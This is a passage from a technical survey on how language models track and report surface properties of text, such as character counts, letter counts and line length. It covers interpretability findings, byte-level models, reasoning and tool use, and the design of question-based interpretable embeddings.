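The answers can also be hard to check. *The African Language Tax* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google don't release the tokenizers for Claude and Gemini. Their services return the number of tokens in a text but not how the text is split. Willison (2026), a programmer who maintains a token-counting tool, wrote that OpenAI hadn't confirmed which tokenizer GPT-6 uses. Another developer had inferred that it was probably the same as GPT-5's, because a test returned 44,794 tokens for each of seven models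 from the two families.

### How a model keeps track of line length

The clearest evidence that a model computes and uses a surface property comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, and a model continuing such text has to start a new line when the next word won't fit. The input doesn't directly state the line width or the number of characters in a token.

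Suppose the maximum width is w characters, the current line has c characters so far, and the next word needs n characters, including the space before it and any punctuation. The model should break the line if

n > w − c

In the main example, the line width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum." The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop, but only eight are left, so the model should start a new line. In a matching example, the next word is "tin", which fits. Gurnee and colleagues also wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and Haiku predicted the line breaks well by the third line.

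Ten of the model's internal patterns respond to the number of characters so far in the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's internal numbers for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. A curve is more practical than a straight line, because 150 counts on a line would either be too close together to tell apart or require very large numbers.

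The model's embedding of each token carries information about the token's length. In the first two layers, several attention heads (units that draw information from other tokens) together estimate the number of characters since the last line break. They count about four characters for each token since the break and adjust for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The estimate from five heads in the first layer accounts for 93% of the variation in the true count.

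To decide whether to break a line, the model uses other heads to compare the count, c, with the width of earlier lines, w. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the edge, and together they give a good estimate of the space left, w − c. Near the end of the network, the model represents the space left and the length of the next word in nearly independent directions, which makes it easy to separate words that fit from words that don't. A simple boundary based on these directions ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't about 91% of the time.

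Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model depends on the stored count. When they removed the dimensions that contain the curve, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. They also replaced the internal pattern for 42 characters with the patterns for other counts, leaving the aluminum text unchanged, and this changed whether the model broke the line.

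Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the model's prediction of a line break by inserting "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. Files that record changes to code use "@@" as a marker, and some of the counting heads treat it as a starting point for their count. They tried 180 two-character strings, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that caused serious disruption mostly looked like code.

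The curve may not be the only way to track line length. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) removed a similar curve from a model and found little effect within the main range of line widths, though errors increased on wider lines.

### From line breaks to questions about length

These experiments don't measure how well Haiku would answer "How many characters are in this line?" The stored count is probably too imprecise for an exact answer, since probes that read it were typically off by about five characters. That precision is enough to tell a 40-character line from an 80-character one, but not whether "strawberry" has nine letters or ten. The count also restarts at every line break, so it doesn't give the length of a text that spans several lines.

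Training data also contains far more examples of line breaking than of reporting line lengths, because every line break in a wrapped document is an example, while people seldom write down how many characters a line has.

There is some evidence that the count can influence an explicit answer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Haiku to compare the lengths of two texts, and inserting "@@" into one of them changed its choice, whichever order the options came in. The model seemed to judge that text by the part after "@@", as if the count had restarted there. This suggests that its answer drew on the same counting heads, but the demonstration doesn't show how often Haiku answers such questions correctly.

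### Asking a model or measuring its probabilities

The probability a model gives to a line break reveals something about its estimate of line length, without anyone asking for that estimate. Linguists test grammar in a similar way, by checking whether a model gives a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied". The two sentences have to be nearly identical because probability also depends on a sentence's meaning, its length and how common its words are, as *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains.

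Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this method with asking the model. They tested six models, from a small Flan-T5 with 80 million parameters to versions of GPT-3.5, on four tasks:

| Task | Measuring | Asking |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a sentence | Probability of the real last word | Probability of the same word after a question about what comes next |
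| Choose the more plausible word | "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" | Which of the two words is more likely? |
| Judge one sentence | Probabilities of the good and bad versions | Is this a good sentence of English? |
| Compare two sentences | Probabilities of the good and bad versions | Which sentence is better, 1 or 2? |

Measuring was nearly always at least as accurate as asking, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. The models that judged grammar better than chance were more accurate when they saw both sentences together than when they judged one at a time. This matters for question-based embeddings, which describe one text at a time.

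Asking a model isn't always less accurate than measuring the probabilities it assigns to sentences, though. In Hu and Levy's small Chinese test of GPT-3.5, asking the model to compare sentences gave the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 60% for measuring.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated the comparison with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Their 1,048 pairs of sentences each differed in one small respect. For each pair, they calculated a measured preference D and a reported preference M:

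D = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

M = log P("1") − log P("2")

M uses the probabilities of the model's possible answers when it is asked which sentence is better. Song and colleagues averaged M over both orders of the sentences to cancel out any bias toward answering "1". They also used prompts that asked about each sentence separately.

Most models did well by both methods, but the two methods often gave different results for the same pair. Cohen's kappa was about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when measured, and larger ones were more accurate when asked.

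Larger models may simply be better at answering questions about grammar, even if their answers don't describe how they generate sentences. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) suggests that prompting a model and measuring its probabilities may test different kinds of knowledge. For instance, a model could learn a rule from grammar books and apply it when asked, whether or not it follows the rule in its own writing.

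### Does a model have special access to its own knowledge?

If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match the probabilities of another model. But a model is also more similar to itself than to any other model, so it could have this advantage without looking inward at all. Song and colleagues therefore included near-copies of the OLMo 2 models, trained on the same data in a different order. The table shows how strongly the models' answers correlated with their own probabilities and with those of other OLMo 2 models:

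| Test material | Own probabilities | Other OLMo 2 models |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, pairs on which models disagreed | 0.134 | 0.145 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Last words in Wikipedia sentences | 0.361 | 0.354 |
| Last words in news sentences | 0.398 | 0.395 |
| Last words in nonsense sentences | 0.161 | 0.155 |
| Last words in random word sequences | 0.188 | 0.180 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The models' answers contained real information about language but showed no sign of coming from special access to their own probabilities.

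*Looking Inward* had found such an advantage when it trained models to predict their own answers, but it didn't control for similarity in this way. Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and neither was better at predicting itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers predicted its behaviour better than other models' explanations did. But those models came from different families, so similarity could account for some of the advantage.

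### What wrong answers and successful probes show

A model can compute the right count and still give the wrong answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested small models on lists that repeat one word. The correct count was readable from the first layer on, but a component about 85% to 93% of the way through the network replaced it with a fixed wrong answer. A model that failed on repeated words could still count repeated digits. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* describes a similar loss in letter counting.

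A yes/no answer can hide information in a simpler way, when the model is biased towards one answer. In one experiment in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model said yes every time, so it was right on exactly half of the questions. But its preference for yes over no was usually stronger when yes was correct, and the strength of that preference separated the two kinds of question with a score of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Requiring a stronger preference before counting the answer as yes raised the accuracy to 81%.

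*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) explains why this is possible. Let Z be the correct answer, R the model's internal numbers just before its output, S the scores it gives to the possible answers, and A the answer it chooses. The model computes S from R and chooses A from S, so information about Z can be lost at each step but not gained:

I(Z; R) ≥ I(Z; S) ≥ I(Z; A)

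Here I(Z; R) is the information, in bits, that R carries about Z. An embedding that records only yes or no keeps A. If the model always outputs yes, A carries no information about the text, even if S carries a lot.

A probe reads a model's internal numbers, so it can succeed where the model fails. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a probe on a model with 14 billion parameters was perfect at a grammar task, while the model's own answers were right only 79.2% of the time. The model may not have been able to use everything the probe found, because a probe is trained separately and may combine the internal numbers in a way the model never does.

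*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows the difference between what probes can read and what affects the answer in models that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the internal activity that represented the objects, but altering that activity no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, altering the corresponding activity changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from it.

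Gurnee and colleagues' replacement test is stronger evidence than a probe, because changing the stored count changed where the model broke the line. The same kind of test could show whether a model uses the count to answer questions about length. If changing the count from 42 to 60 also changed the answer to "Is this line longer than 50 characters?", the answer would depend on the stored count.

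## When do reasoning, code or letter-level input make the answers reliable?

A model that can't report a count directly can often get it right by writing out the steps, and this helps with almost every kind of letter question. Researchers have also let models run programs, trained ordinary models on spelling, and built models that read individual letters. Programs give exact answers where they apply, if the model uses them. Reading individual letters helps less than the tokenizer's role in these mistakes might suggest, unless the model is also trained on letter tasks.

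### Spelling the word out first

To say directly how many r's are in "strawberry", a model has to recover the letters of "str", "aw" and "berry" and add up the r's in a single pass. If it first writes "s t r a w b e r r y", each letter becomes a separate token that it can look back at. It can then keep the count in writing:

| Letter | s | t | r | a | w | b | e | r | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
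| r's so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

At each step, the model only has to read one letter and the previous total, and the last total is the answer.

A model that spells out a word before counting its letters can still misspell it, because it has to recover the letters from its tokens. If it spells "strawberry" as "s t r a w b e r y", even an accurate count of those letters will give two r's instead of three. Llama 3 spelled 94.4% of tokens perfectly in Hiraoka and Inui's test. If its errors were independent, it would spell a word made of three such tokens correctly about 84% of the time.

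The model can also skip a letter or add one in the wrong place. If each of N steps fails independently with probability γ, the whole count is right with probability (1 − γ)ᴺ. At a 1% error rate per step, that probability is 90% for a ten-letter word but 67% for a 40-letter phrase. The answer may also not match the working, as when Llama 2 listed syllable counts that added up to 16 and then reported 11.

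Splitting a phrase into words can be enough for a model to count its letters correctly. In an example from *TASE* (2025), a model asked directly for the number of p's in "rope-a-dope polyposis all-optical" answered six. When it counted word by word, it found two, two and one, for the correct total of five.

### Does reasoning build the count or just report it?

Models might already represent the count internally, and reasoning might only help them report it. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, tested this with a task in which tokenization doesn't hide any letters. They showed seven models one letter per message and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. The standard version used 40 letters, typically split 22 to 18.

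Without reasoning, the models' probabilities for the correct answer scored no better on average than a 50–50 guess in most conditions. The score heavily penalises confident mistakes, so this doesn't mean half the answers were wrong. The direct answers depended mostly on the last few letters. With reasoning, letters at every position had nearly equal influence.

In the reasoning that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back over the letters, wrote down intermediate totals, and used those totals in the final answer. The researchers conclude that reasoning probably builds a count that direct answers lack. Their evidence is a handful of examples from small models, and the conclusion may not hold for every task, since probes have found correct counts inside models that answered wrongly. A written total would help whether a model lacks a count or has one but still answers wrongly.

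Reasoning took more tokens as the number of letters grew, and the models had to reason again for every question. Feedback didn't remove that need. When the models played ten rounds without reasoning and learned after each one whether they were right, their answers got worse and their confidence rose.

Reasoning also has limits in long texts. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) hid up to 20 target items in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and compared 12 pairs of models or settings, with and without reasoning. In the shortest passages, median accuracy without reasoning was 100% for three items, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across the whole range, but accuracy still fell when a long passage contained many target items.

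### Converting a large model to read bytes

If models failed mainly because tokens hide letters, a model that received every letter separately should do well without reasoning. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *One Byte, One Token* (November 2026) on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, so that each byte became one token. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. They kept the rest of the network and trained the model further on text split into bytes.

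They tested both versions on CUTE, a set of tasks that Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024) designed to find out what models know about the letters in their tokens. Eight of its 14 tasks concern letters. A model has to spell a word, put one together from its letters, say whether it contains a letter, choose the more similarly spelled of two words, or insert, delete, replace or swap letters. The other six are similar but use whole words. None of the tasks involves counting. Models from 2024 could usually spell a word but not edit it. Command-R+, for example, was 72.8 points more accurate at inserting words than at inserting letters.

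The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the original Qwen model and the byte version. The row for the eight letter tasks gives their average score.

| Test | Original, direct | Bytes, direct | Original, reasoning | Bytes, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE, all 14 tasks | 75.2 | 84.0 | 89.4 | 91.2 |
| CUTE, eight letter tasks | 61.1 | 74.9 | 90.9 | 92.1 |
| Chinese part of EXECUTE, a multilingual version of CUTE | 81.6 | 93.9 | n/a | n/a |
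| 15 further Chinese tasks | 54.4 | 64.0 | 87.8 | 89.1 |
| – Counting | 12.0 | 36.5 | 93 | 100 |
| – Choosing a character that sounds the same | 96.5 | 57.5 | 99 | 88 |
| – Giving the pinyin | 98.0 | 91.5 | 99 | 88 |
| – Giving the number of strokes | 63.0 | 47.0 | 69 | 34 |

Reasoning helped the original model more than byte-level input did, adding about 30 points on the eight letter tasks compared with 14. A model that can see the letters still has to carry out the operation, whether it is swapping letters or counting them. When asked to swap two letters, the byte version was right only 22.5% of the time if it answered directly, while the original model, which couldn't see the letters, got 94% right by reasoning.

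Many of the errors that remained with reasoning were answers cut off by the output limit. When asked to delete a word from a sentence, the original model answered 64 of 100 questions correctly and hit the limit on the other 36. Its output averaged 3,306 tokens per question.

The byte version also lost some knowledge of Chinese characters. Zhang, Tong and colleagues suggest that it had to relearn what each three-byte sequence stands for and didn't fully recover facts about pronunciation and strokes. They add that reasoning can't make up for this. That holds for stroke counts, which became less accurate with reasoning. But reasoning raised the byte version's score for characters that sound the same from 57.5% to 88%, so it still had some of the knowledge. Without reasoning, it seems to have guessed when unsure, because it chose the first option in 71 of its 85 mistakes on that task.

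Reading bytes is also slow. On the same hardware, the byte version wrote about 24 English characters per second, compared with 115 for the original.

The further training may account for some of the gains, since the original model didn't receive it. *Bolmo* (2025) tests this with a smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which originally scored 56.9 on CUTE. Further training with its usual tokenizer raised the score to 72.9, and a byte version trained on the same data scored 78.6, so about three-quarters of the byte version's improvement didn't depend on bytes. The training data included exercises like those in CUTE, but with different words.

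### Letter access needs practice

Models trained on bytes from the start can do much better. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained pairs of models on about the same amount of text, one reading bytes and the other ordinary tokens. With 200 million parameters, the byte model scored 99.2% on CUTE and the token model 69.9%. With 3 billion, the scores were 99.9% and 80.8%. Letter access can therefore add more than the few points seen in the Qwen conversion.

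Letter-level input doesn't always help much. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) compared a byte model called AU-Net with a token model. AU-Net was better at spelling words (97.3% against 91.5%), but slightly worse at inserting letters (7.8% against 9.6%) and worse at saying whether a word contains a letter (59.8% against 66.7%, where guessing would score 50%).

Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, offer two explanations for such differences, the first of which is the design of the network. To save time, many byte models, including AU-Net, group the bytes into larger units for much of their processing. Edman and Fraser built a small 12-layer model in which ten layers worked on whole words, and it scored 0% on CUTE tasks even after training only on those tasks. When they let the attention in those ten layers reach individual bytes, the score rose to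 64%. A model that used bytes throughout scored 94%.

The other explanation is practice, which a model needs even when it has access to letters. A larger byte model, with about 400 million parameters, scored 97.5% when its final training consisted only of CUTE exercises, but 55.8% when they made up 1% of the data. The matching token model scored 46.4% and 33.1%, so letter access does make the skill easier to learn.

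These CUTE scores don't show that byte models can count letters. The best evidence on whether they can is the Chinese counting task, where the byte version of Qwen was right 36.5% of the time without reasoning.

### Teaching a token model about letters

Most answering models read ordinary tokens, and they can be taught about spelling with less compute than letter-level input requires. In January 2026, Rabe and colleagues proposed spelling-bee embeddings, which average a token's usual embedding with one built from its first 16 bytes and their positions. This adds spelling information without increasing the number of tokens.

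In a model with roughly 800 million parameters, this raised accuracy at counting a letter from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither version reversed any of 100 words, and they usually wrote the word forwards instead. Always answering "1" would probably have beaten both counting scores if the questions were always about a letter that occurs in the word, as in the published example.

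StochasTok, the method from Sims and colleagues, doesn't change the embeddings but randomly splits some tokens during training. The word "example" might appear whole in one place and as "exam" and "ple" in another. Sims and colleagues then trained the models on multiple-choice questions, such as which of four words is the longest or has the most n's. A model with 50 million parameters quickly became nearly perfect if its earlier training had used random splits, while one trained in the usual way never reached high accuracy. The method also worked when it was introduced late, with 2,000 steps of random splits after 30,000 ordinary training steps being enough for near-perfect scores.

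These questions resemble the comparisons of length and letters that a question-based embedding might use. But the largest models in the study had only a few hundred million parameters and had been trained on the same types of question.

The most direct approach is to train a finished model on the question itself. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 7,790 words, each with the correct count of one letter, and tested it on 7,790 others. The table shows how often each version was wrong.

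| Version | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Trained on r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Trained on a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained on m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Training a model to count a particular letter brought its direct answers for that letter to better than 99% accuracy, with no need to reason each time. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learns how many r's each token contains, but it must learn something more, because training on r also removed most of the errors for m. It did almost nothing for a, and the study doesn't explain why, so anyone who relies on this training would have to test every letter separately.

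### Letting a program answer

A model that can run code can write a short program to do the counting, run it, and report the result. In Python, the strawberry question becomes `"strawberry".count("r")`, which gives 3. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) credits two groups with introducing this approach in 2023.

The computer won't miscount, but the model can write the wrong program. For example, `"Raspberry".count("r")` gives 2 instead of 3, because Python treats the capital R as a different letter. The model may also miscopy the text into the program, especially if the text is long, so it is safer to have the program read the original text.

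Code reliably answers questions about letters and their positions, length, and how often a word occurs in the text. Other surface properties require resources besides the text: a pronouncing dictionary for rhyme and syllables in English, word counts from a corpus for how common a word is, and the right tokenizer for tokenization. However, a dictionary may lack names and new words, and Anthropic hasn't released Claude's tokenizer.

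Without these resources, a model might still write a program that seems to work. For example, a program that compares the last four letters of two words would wrongly classify "cough" and "though" as rhymes.

### When models choose to use code

A model that has a tool but doesn't use it answers directly, with the usual risk of error. The user may not notice, because a wrong count looks just like a right one.

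*Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (2024) found that GPT-4o multiplied small numbers without code and large ones with it. It often failed on problems of medium difficulty because overconfidence led it to answer without code. The same may well happen with questions about letters, since they look easy.

More recent evidence also shows models using code mainly for harder tasks. In *E-Bench* (2026), agents worked on tasks from real products and could run code if they chose. The tasks on which they never used code were relatively easy, and those on which they always used it were the most demanding. Using code this way is sensible if a model can tell which tasks are hard for it.

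*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,000 arithmetic problems and a calculator. It counted a model as needing the calculator for a problem if the model got the answer wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Problems that needed the calculator | Share of these on which the model didn't use it |
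|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 578 | 24% |
| Qwen3-4B | 834 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,623 | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,085 | 75% |

Qwen3-8B missed the fewest, but it used the calculator on 1,526 problems that it could reliably solve without it. A probe of a model's internal numbers could often be used to predict whether the model needed the calculator. Most wrong decisions occurred because the models didn't use this information.

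Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found that models tend to overuse tools. On 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. Asking models to consider first whether they needed a tool could be even worse. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then didn't make a valid call.

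Sun and colleagues got better results by using a probe to decide whether the model needed a tool or could answer directly. They then started the model's reply with a sentence stating that decision. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

Neither study asked models to count letters, and both used fairly small open models, so the rates for a current commercial model could be quite different. If the list of questions is fixed, though, whoever writes it doesn't have to rely on the model's judgment and can have a program answer questions like "Does the text contain at least three r's?" every time.

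## What do question-based embeddings ask, and who answers?

The questions in most question-based embeddings are about a text's subject and purpose, and rarely about its form. In QA-Emb, small language models read the text and answer the questions directly. In several later systems, small classifiers instead estimate the answers from an opaque embedding, which limits how well even a good question about letters could work.

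### How QA-Emb gets its questions

Benara and colleagues designed QA-Emb to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. They used six prompts to have GPT-4 write the questions:

1. Write 500 questions that classify a text by its "semantic properties".
2. Write 100 questions that classify sentences from a first-person story.
3. Write 200 questions of the same kind.
4. Write 100 questions about properties of a sentence that might help to predict brain activity, based on neuroscience and psychology.
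5. Write 100 questions about example sentences from the stories, without repeating earlier questions.
6. Write more questions that could apply to a single sentence in a first-person story.

The first prompt called for the most questions and limited them to meaning. The others left room for questions about form, but none of the published wordings mentions letters, length or sound. The six prompts produced 674 questions, although the first five alone called for 1,000.

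Benara and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts brain activity from the answers and penalises the use of many questions, so that questions that add little drop out. Their compact version kept 29, which fall roughly into four groups:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 20 | Does the sentence describe a physical action? Is time mentioned? |
| Dialogue | 3 | Does the sentence include dialogue? |
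| Grammar | 3 | Is the sentence grammatically complex? Does it include a conditional clause? Is it a command? |
| Kinds of words | 3 | Does the sentence contain a proper noun? Numerical information? Technical terminology? |

None of the 29 questions is directly about surface properties such as letters, length, word frequency, rhyme or tokenization. The closest are the questions about grammar and kinds of words. These may carry some surface information indirectly, because complex sentences tend to be long and technical terms tend to be rare.

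Questions about form had little use in this task. QA-Emb received the stories ten words at a time, so "Is it longer than ten words?" would have had the same answer every time, and the regression would have dropped it. The examples in one of the prompts are all in lower case and without punctuation, such as "he takes too long in there getting the pans from", so a question about capital letters would have been equally useless. Some of the 645 discarded questions may have been about form, but the final list includes only questions that helped to predict brain activity.

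In a separate test on sorting texts into groups, Benara and colleagues again requested questions about "semantic content", 25 for each of four datasets. GPT-4 then picked the questions relevant to each dataset, about 26 of the 100 on average. A question about the letter "o" would have been used only if it had been written in response to that request and GPT-4 had then judged it relevant.

### Who answers in QA-Emb, and how accurately

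QA-Emb averages the answers of two small open models, Mistral-7B and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. One prompt has the model answer yes or no and then explain, which is too late for the explanation to improve the answer. Another gives five worked examples and asks for only a yes or no. With both prompts, the models answer directly, without reasoning first, and Mistral-7B often got direct answers wrong on Uzan and Pinter's letter questions.

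Benara and colleagues tested how accurately models answer yes/no questions on 54 datasets, each with its own question. Mistral-7B, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all did fairly well on average, with GPT-4 slightly ahead. The questions cover the following subjects:

- the topic of a text, such as physics, sports or crime
- needs in an emergency, such as shelter or clean water
- opinions and attitudes, such as whether a review is positive or a post is offensive
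- what a question asks for, such as a person, a place or a quantity
- a few other properties, such as whether a text is spam or grammatical

None of the 54 datasets tests letters, length, word frequency or rhyme. The two on grammar come closest. The "asks for a quantity" task doesn't require counting, because a model can recognise that "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" asks for a quantity without working out the answer. The good average is therefore not evidence of how well these models answer surface questions.

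Accuracy was lowest, near 50%, on the question "Is the input about math research?" The texts for which the correct answer was no came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models answered yes to most of them. Accuracy on a yes/no question thus depends on how close the difficult texts are to the boundary between yes and no, as with texts near the threshold of a length question.

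Asking a language model every question about every text is slow, so Benara and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a smaller and older network, to answer all 674 questions at once. Its answers matched Llama 3's 88.5% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often Llama 3 answered no, since a network that answered no to everything would match all of those answers.

### How CQG-MBQA gets its questions

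Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, wanted questions that would work for many tasks, not just one. They considered QA-Emb's questions too generic. Their method, CQG-MBQA, starts from groups of similar texts:

1. Turn 6.8 million texts into opaque embeddings and sort them into 5,000 clusters.
2. For each cluster, show GPT-4o-mini six texts from inside it and 36 from outside, half of them from the three nearest clusters. Have it write ten questions whose answer is yes for all six and no for all 36.
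3. Have GPT-4o-mini answer each question for five texts from the cluster and five from outside, and score the question by how much more often it says yes inside.
4. Keep up to four of the best questions per cluster, leaving out any whose wording is too similar to that of a question already chosen.

This left 9,614 questions. Sun and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question that separates whales and dolphins from sharks, giraffes and eagles: "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" Asking "Does it live in water?" would not separate them, because sharks also live in water.

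The prompt allows questions about form, since it only specifies "properties of an article". But a question about letters is very unlikely to fit the required pattern of answers if letters are unrelated to topic. Suppose one text in seven contains at least three k's, whatever its subject. The probability that six given texts all do and 36 others all don't is (1/7)⁶ × (6/7)³⁶, or about 1 in 30 million. Any other proportion makes the probability lower.

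GPT-4o-mini doesn't always follow the instruction, so Sun and colleagues score the questions afterwards. If it wrote a question about letters anyway, that question would be scored for quality too.

### Why a letter question scores near zero

The quality score is the share of yes answers inside the cluster minus the share outside:

quality = (yes answers inside ÷ 5) − (yes answers outside ÷ 5)

To see what this rewards, let b₁ be the share of texts inside the cluster for which yes is the correct answer, and b₀ the share outside. Let h be the probability that the model says yes when yes is correct, and f the probability that it says yes when no is correct. The expected share of yes answers inside is b₁h + (1 − b₁)f, and the same formula with b₀ gives the share outside. Subtracting one from the other gives

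expected quality = (b₁ − b₀)(h − f)

The first factor measures how much the property depends on the topic, and the second measures how well the model answers. Here are three cases with made-up numbers:

| Question | b₁ | b₀ | h | f | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the cluster's topic, answered well | 100% | 5% | 95% | 5% | 0.86 |
| About a letter, answered perfectly | 40% | 40% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
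| About a letter, answered by guessing | 40% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A question about letters scores zero on average whether the model counts them perfectly or answers at random, so the filter's removal of the question doesn't show that the model answered it badly. This is an inference from the formula, and Sun and colleagues didn't test it.

With only ten texts per question, chance also affects the score. In the second case, the score would reach 0.6 or more about 5% of the time, so an occasional question about letters could pass.

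The argument also depends on the property being unrelated to topic, and length may well be related to it. If one cluster consisted mainly of headlines and its neighbours of full articles, "Is it shorter than 15 words?" would separate them and could score highly. Length questions are therefore more likely to survive than letter questions.

### Why two length questions may count as duplicates

A question about length that scores well can still be removed as a duplicate. Sun and colleagues turn each question into an opaque embedding and compare the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If the similarity exceeds 0.8, they keep only one of the two questions.

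"Does the text have more than 10 words?" and "Does the text have more than 20 words?" differ by a single number, so their similarity could easily exceed 0.8. This is another inference, since nobody seems to have published the similarity of such a pair. If it's correct, the embedding loses information that the two questions would have provided together:

| Length of text | More than 10 words? | More than 20 words? |
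|---|---|---|
| 5 words | No | No |
| 15 words | Yes | No |
| 30 words | Yes | Yes |

With both questions, all three texts have different answers. Without the second question, the texts of 15 and 30 words look the same.

Finer measurements of length would lose more information. Five questions that sort texts into six equally common length groups together provide log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, but if only one of them is kept, it provides at most one bit. Questions about different letters could also be reduced to one, because "Does it contain a q?" and "Does it contain a z?" also have nearly identical wording.

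Comparing the questions' answers instead of their wording would avoid this. The two length questions have different correct answers for every text of 11 to 20 words, so a filter based on answers would keep both if enough texts fell in that range.

### Answers without reading the text

Once CQG-MBQA has its questions, GPT-4o-mini answers each of them for about 1,000 training texts. It receives up to 20 questions per prompt and replies with a numbered list of yeses and nos, so these are direct answers too. They are used to train one classifier per question, and the classifiers answer the questions for all new texts.

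The classifiers never receive the text itself. An existing network, UAE-Large-V1, first turns text t into an opaque embedding e, and classifier Cᵢ answers question i from that:

e = Enc(t)

aᵢ = 1 if σ(Cᵢ(e)) > τ, otherwise 0

Here σ turns the classifier's output into a probability, and τ is the threshold for a yes, normally 0.5. Sun and colleagues freeze the embedding network and train only the classifiers. Two texts with the same opaque embedding get the same answer to every question, however different their letters are.

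Each classifier is in effect a probe trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers. The answer to a letter question could be wrong for three reasons: GPT-4o-mini may miscount letters in the training texts, the opaque embedding may not contain the information, or the classifier may fail to extract it. A better answering model would fix only the first problem. Questions about length may also work better than questions about letters here, since Conneau and colleagues could often recover length from an opaque embedding.

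Sun and colleagues report that the classifiers are 96% accurate, meaning that they agree with GPT-4o-mini that often on texts held out from training. The figure doesn't measure agreement with people or with a program that counts. It is also less impressive than it sounds. GPT-4o-mini answered no in 846,089 of the 958,734 test cases, so a classifier that always answered no would have scored 88%.

The classifiers' yes answers are less reliable than the overall figure suggests. The classifiers answered yes in 97% of the cases where GPT-4o-mini did, but only 74% of their yes answers matched GPT-4o-mini's. This matters for anyone who reads the embedding to see why two texts are similar, because they will look mostly at the yes answers.

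A failure on surface questions would also be hard to see in an average over thousands of questions. If one of the 9,614 questions were about letters and its classifier did no better than chance, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.005 percentage points. With 100 such questions, it would fall by only about half a percentage point.

The same test data suggests that the ten-text quality check is loose. Half of the labelled texts for each question came from the cluster the question was written to describe, and the question was supposed to get a yes for all of those. If the test cases had the same mix, the 12% of yes answers overall means that GPT-4o-mini said yes to at most about 23% of the texts from a question's own cluster.

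### What it would cost to have a model read every text

Classifiers are used to save money. Sun and colleagues estimated the cost of having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions about each of the 8.8 million texts in MS MARCO, a collection used to test search engines. At 20 questions per prompt, those 88 billion answers would take 4.4 billion prompts and cost $244,551. The classifiers do the same job for about $41, including $31 for the training answers.

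The estimate assumes that the model answers directly. At the prices Sun and colleagues used, 1.5 trillion input tokens cost $112,500. The remaining $132,000 pays for about 440 billion output tokens, or five per answer, which is just enough for a number, a yes or no, and a line break.

Written-out reasoning would add output tokens to every answer, at $0.30 per million. The table keeps the 20-question prompts and changes only the length of the reasoning:

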